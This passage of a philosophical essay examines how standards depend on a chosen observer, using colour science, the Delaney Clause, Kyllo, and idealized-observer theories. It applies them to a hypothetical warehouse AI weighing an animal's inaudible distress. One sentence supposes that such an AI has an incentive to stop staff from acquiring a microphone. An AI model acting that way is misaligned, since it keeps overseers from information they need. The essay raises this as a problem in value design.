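| Ann | 3.8, 3.8, 4 | 3.9, 3.9, 4 |
| Ben | 4.2, 4.2, 4 | 4.1, 4.1, 4 |

The two lights match for the average observer but not for Ann or Ben, so averaging several observers can erase a difference that every one of them can see. The common refinement of Ann's and Ben's quotients would keep it.

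Real eyes vary by more than this. Asano, Fairchild and Blondé (2016), in *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model*, identified eight physical traits that make people with normal colour vision differ. The density of the yellow pigment near the centre of the retina has a standard deviation of about 37% of the average, and the density of the lens about 19%. The wavelengths to which the receptors respond most also vary by a nanometre or two between people. The lens darkens with age, but *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* notes that its density varies by about 25% either side of the average even among people under 30.

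These differences matter most for light concentrated at a few wavelengths. A broad spectrum averages them out, whereas the effect of a narrow band depends on a person's sensitivity at roughly one wavelength. In *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics*, Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026) simulated 151 people looking at colours made from narrow bands of laser light. Every mixture exactly matched the intended colour for the standard observer. With the bands that gave the finest control over colour, the colours the simulated people saw differed from the intended ones by 1.9 to 4.9 units on average, where 1 unit is roughly the smallest difference people notice. When the researchers chose bands to minimize disagreement, the error fell to between 0.6 and 1.9 units.

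The 1931 observer has become less reliable as lighting and screens have changed. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) explains that screens with a wide range of colours tend to use narrower bands of light, so a screen calibrated for the standard observer is more likely to look wrong to individuals. Korchagin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people matched the whites of an LCD screen and a laser projector by eye. By the standard formula, some of those matches were 18.5 units apart.

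The CIE built its 1931 standard observer partly on a 1924 curve for the brightness of each wavelength. That curve underestimates the eye's sensitivity to blue light, and the standard inherited this error. Stockman wrote that the choice of this curve "continues to plague colorimetry and photometry 100 years later".

In 1964 the CIE added a second observer for larger patches of colour. The experiments behind the 1931 observer used a patch 2 degrees wide, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. The newer experiments used a 10-degree patch and many more subjects, including 49 in one experiment. The CIE kept the 1931 observer, and the current edition of its *Colorimetry* still specifies both. LD+A (2022), a lighting magazine, describes the 1964 observer as probably more accurate but reports that the industry rarely uses it. When a standard exists mainly for comparison, even a better replacement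 has a drawback, because old and new measurements no longer agree.

### Cancer-causing additives at any dose

The CIE's standard leaves out differences that a better instrument could detect. At the other extreme, US food law once made a food illegal if it contained even the smallest amount of a prohibited substance that any laboratory could find.

In 1958 James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led a two-year inquiry into chemicals in food, persuaded a House committee to add a last-minute clause to a bill on food additives. Under the Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had objected that its own version of the bill already banned hazardous additives, so singling out cancer was unnecessary. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), which traces this history,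 explains that the clause prohibits carcinogens "in even the most minute concentrations".

Supporters of the clause argued that medical science could not establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. If no dose is known to be safe, banning every detectable amount is a reasonable precaution. But the smallest detectable amount keeps falling. Suppose a carcinogenic additive leaves 10 parts per billion in a food. If laboratories can detect only 1 part per million or more, they find nothing and the food stays on sale. Once a laboratory can detect 1 part per billion, the same food becomes illegal, although people are eating no more of the chemical than before.

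Some new bans instead followed better animal studies, which showed that chemicals already in use caused cancer. Those studies revealed a harm, whereas a more sensitive measurement of a known carcinogen only shows that a small amount is present.

The rule looked even stranger when applied to pesticides. For raw crops, the law let regulators weigh a pesticide's risk against the need for food and set a permitted level, called a tolerance. Processed food could contain the pesticide up to the same level, but if it contained more, the residue counted as an additive and the Delaney Clause applied. Suppose the tolerance for a carcinogenic pesticide on grapes is 1 part per million, and some grapes contain 0.9. Drying them removes about three quarters of their weight, so the raisins contain 3.6 parts per million and are illegal. But a hundred of the raisins contain no more pesticide than the hundred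 grapes they were made from.

Regulators looked for ways to soften the rule. One was to test the additive as a whole instead of everything in it. Michigan State University explains that the FDA allows an ingredient with a trace of a carcinogenic impurity if the ingredient itself doesn't cause cancer. Another was to estimate the risk. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, reports that regulators began to treat an additive's risk as negligible if it would cause less than one extra case of cancer per million people over their lifetimes. If 300 million people ate the additive, that would allow up to 300 cases. Setting such a limit means judging how much harm to accept, which the clause had not left to regulators. When the Environmental Protection Agency relaxed its limits on several pesticides in 1988 because it considered the risk negligible, an environmental group sued, and a federal appeals court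 overturned the decision in 1992.

Congress changed the law for pesticide residues in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which the House passed by 417 votes to 0 (Environmental Law Reporter, 2011). Save My Exams' study guide *Delaney Clause of Food, Drug, & Cosmetic Act* summarizes the new standard as "reasonable certainty of no harm". The test became whether the amount of a carcinogen was likely to hurt anyone, rather than whether a laboratory could find it.

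Such a test is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. Meadows (1996), who criticized the reform, quoted a description of earlier pesticide regulation as "a virtual nightmare of inadequate data". A complete ban doesn't require an estimate of how risk changes with dose, which is an advantage when nobody has a reliable one.

The Delaney Clause still applied to other additives after 1996, even when the responsible agency thought they were harmless. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* describes a later case in which rodents had developed tumours after eating extraordinarily large amounts of certain synthetic flavourings. The FDA said the flavourings were safe for people in the amounts found in food, but the clause required it to act against them.

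### Heat from a house

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. Looking at a house from the street doesn't count as a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court had to decide whether it becomes one when the police use an instrument that detects what eyes can't.

In 1992, federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps. They scanned his house from across the street with a thermal imager, which turns infrared radiation into a picture. The roof over the garage and one wall were unusually hot. Partly because of this scan, a judge issued a warrant, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

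The Court decided, by five votes to four, that the scan was itself a search. Justice Scalia wrote that using technology to learn about the inside of a home counts as a search if the police would otherwise have had to go in, at least when the technology is "not in general public use". The aim was to preserve the level of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in the eighteenth century.

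The condition about public use fits badly with that aim, because it lets the standard change with the market instead of fixing it in the eighteenth century. In dissent, Justice Stevens called the condition "somewhat perverse", since the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive devices become easier to get. He also objected that the Court had not said how much use was enough. Manufacturers had already made close to a thousand imagers of this model and at least 4,000 of its predecessor, and anyone could rent one by telephone. Scalia replied that the condition came from earlier cases, including one in which the Court had allowed police to look into a garden from a plane because flights overhead were routine. Thermal imaging was not yet routine, so he declined to reconsider the condition. The decision does not settle whether protection would disappear once everyone owned an imager.

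The judges also disagreed about time and inference, which both affect an observer's quotient. Stevens said a neighbour might notice a warm roof when snow melted on it. Scalia answered that nobody outside could have detected the heat that night without an imager. Stevens counted what an ordinary person could find out in suitable weather, while Scalia counted what they could find out at the time. Stevens also argued that the agents had only measured heat outside the house and inferred the rest, and that an inference can't be a search. Scalia considered the measurement itself a search, whatever the agents inferred from it.

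The government proposed that only "intimate details" of life at home be protected from scans. Scalia rejected this test because police can't know what a device will reveal before they use it. Even a crude imager might show when someone takes a bath each night, while a sophisticated one might show only that a closet light is on. Stevens cared more about consequences, and doubted that homeowners would mind if someone noticed how warm their walls were.

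### When consequences replaced detection

| Standard | Purpose | Whose powers of detection count | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIE 1931 observer | Comparable measurements of colour | An average of 17 people | Narrow-band lights made its errors larger |
| Delaney Clause | Keeping carcinogens out of food | The most sensitive laboratory | Better chemistry made more food illegal |
| *Kyllo* | Privacy at home | The public, with the devices it commonly uses | Protection may shrink as devices spread |

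In each case, the standard's effects could change while its wording stayed the same. Agreeing on a fixed observer for AI systems would therefore not keep the results constant, because the AI and other new technology would keep changing what there is to observe.

Only the rule for pesticide residues changed from a standard based on detection to one based on consequences. The change made sense because chemists could measure amounts far too small to do noticeable harm, and regulators could at least roughly estimate the harm. In the other two cases, detection is closer to what people care about. A colour difference that nobody can see doesn't affect how anything looks, and being observed at home is a loss of privacy even if nothing else follows from it. The animal in the warehouse wall is more like the person who eats the pesticide, because its distress doesn't depend on anyone detecting it.

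The three approaches give different results in the warehouse. Adopting an average human observer, like the CIE's, would erase D permanently. Under a rule like the one in *Kyllo*, the animal would start to count once enough people owned ultrasonic microphones. Hobbyists already use them to listen to bats, so someone would have to decide how many owners are enough. Under a rule like the Delaney Clause, the AI would have to prevent any distress it could detect. Even if a faint call meant a loss of only 0.04 instead of 4, the AI would still have to open the wall, at a loss of 1.

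A test of consequences avoids all three results, since under it the AI would free an animal whose distress lowers utility by 4 and ignore the faint call. But applying the test requires the figure of 4. Congress could replace a test of detection with a test of harm because everyone already agreed that cancer was bad and disputed only how much of it a residue would cause. The staff have not yet agreed that the animal's distress matters. Until they do, the AI can estimate how much the animal suffers, but not how much utility is lost.

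## Whether an idealized observer removes the arbitrariness

A conventional standard depends on who wrote it and when. An idealized observer might avoid this. We could work out which distinctions someone with much better senses, information or reasoning could make, and keep those, instead of averaging the vision of 17 people. Nobody would have to choose the observer if there were only one way to be ideal.

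### Four candidates

People sometimes say that a difference is real if someone could detect it "in principle". That someone could be any of four observers. The weakest is a human with today's instruments. The second also gets honest answers from an AI. The third works at the limit of science, with every instrument people will ever develop. The strongest can make every measurement that the laws of physics allow.

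The three warehouse facts hardly distinguish these observers, so I will add a fourth. Suppose beetles live in the grain, and whether they are in pain (B) depends on a pattern of nerve activity that no existing instrument, including the AI's, can record.

| Observer | S | T | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with today's instruments | kept | kept | kept if they may use an ultrasonic microphone | erased |
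| Humans with honest AI reports | kept | kept | kept if they think to ask, or the AI volunteers it | erased |
| Science at its limit | kept | kept | kept | kept if anyone ever builds the instrument |
| Every physically possible measurement | kept | kept | kept | kept |

The original example stipulated that no report from a machine ever reaches the staff. All four candidates lift this restriction, so all four can keep D. This is a good reason to idealize, since the staff's own quotient erased D only because those reports couldn't reach them. But the candidates differ on whether to keep B. If one way of storing grain hurts beetles and another doesn't, the AI's choice between the two could depend on which observer we call ideal.

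### Too many distinctions, or a cut-off

Choosing the strongest observer would avoid an arbitrary limit, but this observer makes far too many distinctions. Each gram of sugar in the warehouse contains about 2 × 10²² carbon atoms, almost all of them the stable isotopes carbon-12 or carbon-13. An observer who could map these isotopes would need a separate class for each arrangement, and a single gram has about 2 to the power of 2 × 10²² arrangements, a number with more than 10²¹ digits.

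The resulting quotient still merges exact duplicates, such as the corridor states that differed only in an inert flag. It also excludes Kosoy's Flying Spaghetti Monster, because no possible experiment could reveal the Monster's condition. But it no longer gives us a small model for translating values, and it loses the learnability that Kosoy wanted. If a difference would show up only in a detector the size of a planet, neither the staff nor the AI can run an experiment to estimate what it is worth.

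Having more classes also doesn't determine which ones matter. The strongest observer distinguishes every pattern of activity in a beetle's nerves, but none of the classes in its partition is labeled as pain.

Any weaker observer needs a cut-off. "Today's instruments" requires a date and some rule about cost, because only some people have access to a hospital scanner. "Honest AI reports" requires us to choose an AI and decide how many questions people may ask it. Science at its limit also requires a choice, even though nature seems to supply the stopping point. A particle accelerator larger than the Earth might break no law of physics, but nobody is likely to build one. We could count only the instruments that people will actually build, which makes the standard depend on future budgets, or count every instrument they could build, which brings us close to the strongest observer again.

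A cut-off is harmless when moving it makes no difference. An ultrasonic microphone is cheap, so almost any limit on cost would keep D. We can't say whether the same is true of B, because nobody knows what instrument it would require or whether such an instrument is possible.

### Improvements with no smallest version

Perhaps we should improve people's senses only enough to match the best that several observers can do between them. This works for partitions, because two quotients always have a coarsest common refinement. But there may be no smallest improvement that achieves this for noisy sensors, which we compared earlier using Blackwell's ordering.

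Suppose stock can be fresh, stale or toxic, and three people each have an alarm for one of these conditions. Each alarm sounds with probability 5/6 when the stock is in its own condition and 1/3 when it isn't. A least common improvement would be a sensor whose readings we could scramble to imitate all three alarms, and which any other sensor with this ability could imitate. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, give two sensors that show why none exists. Here each shows red, amber or green with these probabilities:

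| Condition of the stock | First sensor (red, amber, green) | Second sensor (red, amber, green) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Stale | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Toxic | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

Either sensor can imitate all three alarms. With the first sensor, the imitation "fresh" alarm sounds whenever the light is amber and half the time when it is red. It then sounds with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 for fresh stock and 1/3 for stale or toxic stock. With the second sensor, it sounds whenever the light is red and half the time when it is amber. The other two alarms can be imitated the same way with different colours.

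A least common improvement would therefore have to be something both sensors could imitate. Bertschinger and Rauh show that this is impossible by treating every alarm you could build from a sensor as a point in space, whose coordinates are the alarm's chances of sounding in each of the three conditions. The points for one sensor fill a solid, and every face of that solid looks the same after half a turn about its centre, as a parallelogram does. The solid for a least common improvement would have to be exactly the overlap of the two sensors' solids. But the overlap has triangular faces, and a triangle looks different after half a turn, so no sensor has that solid.

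A least common improvement, the smallest improvement that matches everyone, always exists when there are only two conditions, such as toxic and safe, but may not exist when there are three or more. Somebody would then have to choose among the first sensor, the second one and all three alarms side by side. Under sensory equivalence each of these options separates all three conditions, so the problem concerns accuracy. Someone with unlimited readings can ignore it, but real observers must often decide after one or two.

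### Measurements that exclude each other

There is also not really a single strongest observer, because no one can make certain pairs of quantum measurements together on the same object. Physicists call such measurements incompatible. *Incompatible measurements in quantum information science*, a 2021 review, treats them as a resource for tasks such as distinguishing quantum states.

You can always get a noisy version of both results by tossing a coin to decide which measurement to make, then making up a random result for the other. Each result you report is then genuine half the time. You can do better for some pairs of measurements, but *Maximally incompatible quantum observables* (2013) proves that you can't for position and momentum if the noise consists of replacing some genuine results with random ones. According to *Comparing the degrees of incompatibility inherent in probabilistic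 physical theories* (2012), no probabilistic theory could contain a more incompatible pair.

The quotient is still well defined, because two states count as different if some experiment would give different odds for them, and different pairs of states can need different experiments. But no single observer could have the resulting view of the world, because someone who measures a particle's position precisely can't also measure what its momentum was. "Whatever an ideal observer could detect" therefore combines abilities that no one observer could have together. This makes no practical difference to the animal, because listening to a wall doesn't interfere with testing food.

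### Observable to us

In 1980 Bas van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only for theories that are right about observable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives his rough guide that something is observable if we would observe it in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut near them could see them. Seeing something with instruments doesn't count, so viruses are not observable.

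Van Fraassen's criterion gives an odd result in the warehouse. An animal in a wall is observable in the same way as a moon of Jupiter, since anyone in the right place would see it, but its call is unobservable because a human can't hear it from any distance. So the criterion, which keeps human senses as they are but lets the observer be anywhere, differs from the human's quotient as well as from all four candidates.

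Paul Churchland objected to giving position this special role. People can move around but can't change their size, and he thought this accident too weak a basis for distinguishing observable from unobservable things. The same is true of sound, since we can walk towards a noise but can't change which pitches we hear.

Grover Maxwell had earlier denied that there was any line to draw between the observable and the unobservable. Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* quotes Maxwell's series of cases, which runs from looking through a window pane to using glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and then a powerful one. Observation doesn't obviously stop at any step. Van Fraassen accepted that "observable" is vague, but thought it useful as long as some cases are clear. That is a good answer for a philosophy of science, which can leave borderline cases undecided, but it doesn't work for a quotient,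 which has to either merge two states or separate them.

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, also argued that a microscope isn't like a window. He compared its images to a rainbow, which many people can see and photograph although there is no coloured arch at any particular place. If you see a tree reflected in water, you can look at the tree and check how the two are related. You can't look at a tiny organism without a microscope, so you have to assume that the image matches something. Suppose the AI shows the staff a graph of the ultrasound. If they can open the wall and find an animal, the graph is like the reflection of a tree. An AI's graph of pain in a beetle would be more like the microscope image, because people would have nothing to compare it to.

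### When better observers join the community

For van Fraassen, what counts as observable depends on who "we" are. Churchland imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached over the left eye, who would say that they see viruses. Van Fraassen replied that if we accept the humanoids as members of our community, viruses become observable to us. If we don't, he said, the humanoids are instruments shaped like people, and we can treat them as reliable indicators of whatever a person with a microscope would detect.

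In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, Dellsén calls this case "epistemic immigration" and distinguishes it from "epistemic upgrading", where existing members improve their own senses. Giving the staff ultrasonic hearing would be upgrading, whereas accepting the AI as a member would make the animal's call observable to "us" without changing anyone's hearing. Van Fraassen's theory doesn't determine whether we should accept the AI. Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, describes the relevant community as human, which would exclude the AI, but this is again a decision about whom to count. Dellsén calls the line between observable and unobservable a "free parameter" of constructive empiricism, and notes that someone could consistently count as observable whatever widely available, reliable microscopes detect.

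He also raises a problem we have met before. If a theory succeeds by being right about what its community can observe, better senses can only put that success at risk. Scientists would then have a reason to avoid better senses, which they plainly want. An AI that counts only what the staff can detect has a similar reason to stop the staff from buying a microphone.

In a 2024 reply, van Fraassen considered a community whose new members report things the old members can't observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such reports could cause new trouble for a theory only if they contradicted it and the old members couldn't reproduce them with instruments. In that case, the old members could reasonably decline to count them as observations.

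The staff can reproduce the AI's report about the animal by borrowing a microphone, so accepting the AI gives them no information they couldn't get from an instrument. If no instrument could check the report, they might decline to believe it. That is a cautious way to choose theories, but it risks neglecting something that may be suffering. Opening the wall would still be worthwhile if the report had an even chance of being true. Van Fraassen's distinction is about which beliefs science requires, and people can care about things they only suspect exist.

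### An observer who perceives everything

Moral philosophers have used idealized observers to explain what makes moral judgments true. According to Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-ethical facts and is "omnipercipient", able to imagine every fact as vividly as if perceiving it. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's remark that a plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

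The four earlier candidates detect that an animal is calling, but Firth's observer also vividly imagines what the animal's distress is like and responds to it. If all such observers responded in the same way, their response would determine w, the weight on that distress, and not just whether the model keeps D.

Richard Brandt, who defended a version of the theory himself, objected that ideal observers might disagree. He had studied the moral views of Hopi people in Arizona, and reported that adults didn't object when children played with captured birds so roughly that the birds usually died. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but didn't find one. Critics have doubted that an outsider could rule out such a belief. If Brandt was right, two observers could both fully perceive a bird's distress, but only one of them might mind and want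 to free it.

We also have no obvious way to find out what Firth's observer would approve of, or why its approval should matter to us. Kawall has defended the theory against such worries, but Ben-Moshe doubts some of his answers and prefers a more modest observer taken from Adam Smith. We judge other people and see them judging us, then notice that some of our judges are misinformed or have something to gain. So we imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no stake. Any society can construct this standard from its own experience, without knowing what a godlike mind would think.

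But the spectator could inherit that society's blind spots. In a slaveholding society, a spectator might weigh everyone's interests fairly while leaving the slaves out of "everyone". Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, where the spectator represents any person and takes into account all the people an action affects. This rules out slavery, but it doesn't help the animal unless we also count animals. Even an observer who could hear every call in the building would still have to decide whose interests to weigh.

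### Experiences that don't fit in one mind

It may also be impossible for one mind to perceive everything. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls an objection that he, Connie Rosati and others made to the theory that what is good for you depends on what you would want if you knew exactly what each possible life would be like. Sobel's example was a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you could have had, you would have to experience them one after another, and by the second you would already have kissed someone.

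Erasing your memory before each kiss would restore the experience, but then you would have nothing to compare it with. You could keep written notes, but reading that a kiss was wonderful doesn't give you the perfect acquaintance with it that the theory requires.

The problem is harder in the animal's case, because part of its distress may come from not understanding where it is or whether it will ever get out. An observer who knows that the AI could open the wall doesn't share this fear, and one who doesn't know can't compare the animal's distress with the cost of the rescue. Observers can still learn a lot about distress without reproducing it exactly, as vets do. But if we accept partial understanding, we again have to decide how much is enough.

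### Why idealize at all?

In 2005 David Enoch questioned whether philosophers who base values on people's responses are entitled to improve those responses first. In his example, it makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, repairs could not make the reading more accurate. Similarly, if the animal's distress is bad whatever anyone thinks, we have a good reason to give people better information about it. But if its badness consists in people's disapproval, why should we replace their actual disapproval with the disapproval they would have after listening to a microphone?

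Sobel replied that information lets people respond to the option they are really facing. Researchers testing which ice cream someone likes best might have the person clean their palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting. These steps give the person an accurate impression of each flavour, and the researchers don't need to know in advance which one the person should prefer. Similarly, someone who wants to marry a high school sweetheart may be imagining a marriage quite unlike the one they would get. Sobel concluded that an informed desire is more genuinely a desire for its object.

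Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's argument still helps with D. If the staff choose to leave the wall closed without knowing about the animal, the option they have in mind is a building where nobody suffers, which doesn't exist. Telling them about the animal corrects their picture of the option. Sobel was writing about what is good for a person, and the animal doesn't affect how the staff's own lives feel, but he thought his argument extended to reasons for action in general.

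The argument justifies some improvements much better than others. The staff don't need to know about the carbon isotopes in the sugar to understand what leaving the wall closed involves. Sobel notes that two philosophers in this tradition asked for less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine the options accurately. The argument also gives no reason to make the staff kinder or more patient, because those changes would alter the staff themselves instead of correcting their picture of the choice.

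Enoch allowed an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. People who design an AI are in a similar position. They can say that informed responses should guide the AI because uninformed ones lead to results people later regret, without claiming that informed responses are what makes anything good. But then they have to defend the choice by its results, and people may disagree about which results are better.

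### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building a standard of this kind, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, into an AI's goals. The AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we had developed further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

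Under this proposal, nobody has to decide in advance which differences are observable. People who knew more would know about the animal, and the AI would consider whether they would want to free it. The AI would presumably ignore the isotopes, since people seem unlikely to care about them however much they knew.

But the conditions in the proposal need different justifications. Sobel's reply supports having us know more, but not making us more like the people we wish we were, which changes our values as well as our information. One member of staff may wish to be more compassionate, while another wishes to be less sentimental about animals. People who developed together for longer might influence each other differently depending on who met whom first. The AI would need rules for all of this before it could predict anything, and a small change to the rules could change w.

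Brandt's objection also applies. If well-informed people would still disagree about animals, there is no coherent wish for the AI to carry out. Someone must then specify how much agreement is enough and how to treat a small group with strong feelings.

Adrià Moret argued in 2023 that an AI should extrapolate what all sentient beings would want, not only what humans would want. This would include animals and any digital minds that can feel. Extrapolating only humans would be enough if humans who knew more would care about animals as much as they deserve, but that assumes a great deal about humans, and if it is wrong, the animals have no say. Moret's alternative avoids this risk, but it requires us to say which beings are sentient and what it would mean for a mouse to know more and think faster. We would need an answer about B before we could decide whether to include the beetles.

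### Keeping what people would care about

If no observer is uniquely ideal, the AI could instead keep the distinctions people would care about once they could perceive and understand them. In the warehouse, it could play the staff its recording of the animal at a tenth of the original speed, which lowers a 40 kHz call to an audible 4 kHz. It could then explain where the sound came from and ask whether they would give up anything to stop it.

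The model would stay small without the many microscopic states, because the staff would care about D and ignore the isotopes. Sobel's argument also gives us a reason to improve people's information and a rough point at which to stop, when they have an accurate picture of the choice.

But this test departs from the original idea of the predictive quotient, which was to simplify the world by prediction alone before translating any values. Here, distinctions are kept based on people's values, and the AI's sensors only provide the candidates. The test isn't circular, because people can react to an example without having assigned a utility to every state in the AI's model. Its result does depend on which people are asked and how they react.

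Suppose seven of ten staff would pay to free the animal after hearing the slowed recording, but only three would pay after reading a note about a signal in the north wall. A majority rule would keep D after the recording and erase it after the note. We can reduce this problem by setting a lower bar, so that the AI keeps D if even a few people care after any accurate presentation. Keeping a distinction takes few resources and doesn't commit anyone to caring about it. But in a large enough population someone will care about nearly every difference, so the AI might have to keep almost all of them, and we would still have to choose where to set the bar.

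The AI also can't present every possible distinction. If it selects them by their resemblance to things people already care about, it could miss a harm unlike any they have met. And some distinctions may be impossible to present. A slowed recording of an ultrasonic call works because it sounds like distress, but we don't know what presentation would let a person perceive pain in a beetle. We can't use the test to reach a verdict on B.

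### Acting on what all reasonable standards share

We could also have the AI act only when all reasonable standards agree, instead of looking for one correct observer. Ben-Moshe quotes a related idea from Thomas Carson, who thought that if ideal observers agreed about only some moral issues, the theory would fall between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

We have to compare actions rather than apply this to the distinctions themselves, because the strongest observer keeps nearly every distinction, so there are almost none that all standards erase. Suppose the AI acts if no reasonable standard ranks the result lower and at least one ranks it higher. The table applies this rule to two standards, one that erases D and one that gives the animal's distress its original weight. It also includes the noisy fan from an earlier section, which at speed n makes the stock better by √n and the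 animal worse off by n.

| Choice | Change if the standard erases D | Change if it values D | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free the animal at a cost of 1 | −1 | +3 | Leaves the wall closed |
| Free the animal during repairs, at no cost | 0 | +4 | Frees it |
| Raise the fan's speed from 0 to 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | Raises it |
| Raise the speed from 0.25 to 1 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Leaves it at 0.25 |
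| Lower the speed from 4 to 0.25 | −1.5 | +2.25 | Leaves it at 4 |

The rule does well in several of these cases without anyone having to decide which standard is right. It frees the animal when the rescue requires no sacrifice, and if the fan starts at zero, the AI stops at 0.25, which is the best speed when D counts. It also prevents the disaster in which the fan gets louder forever.

Somebody had to decide which standards were reasonable. If we exclude any standard that erases D, on the grounds that it reflects only the limits of human hearing, the first row changes and the AI frees the animal at a cost of 1. Adding a standard can sometimes make the AI act, as in the second row, where only the standard that values D favours the rescue. But a single standard can also block any action it ranks lower, so anyone who wants the wall to stay closed needs only one suitable standard on the list.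 If the list includes every conceivable view, the AI will almost never act.

The rule's result also depends on the fan's starting speed. The fourth and fifth rows use the same two standards, but the fan stays at 0.25 if it starts there and at 4 if it starts there. By the standard that values D, the second outcome is 2.25 worse. We could tell the AI to compare its options with the warehouse as it was before anyone installed the fan. It would then turn the fan down to 0.25, since both standards rank that above no fan. But both also rank a speed of 0.5 above no fan, so the AI would need a further rule for choosing between speeds, and the two standards rank those speeds differently.
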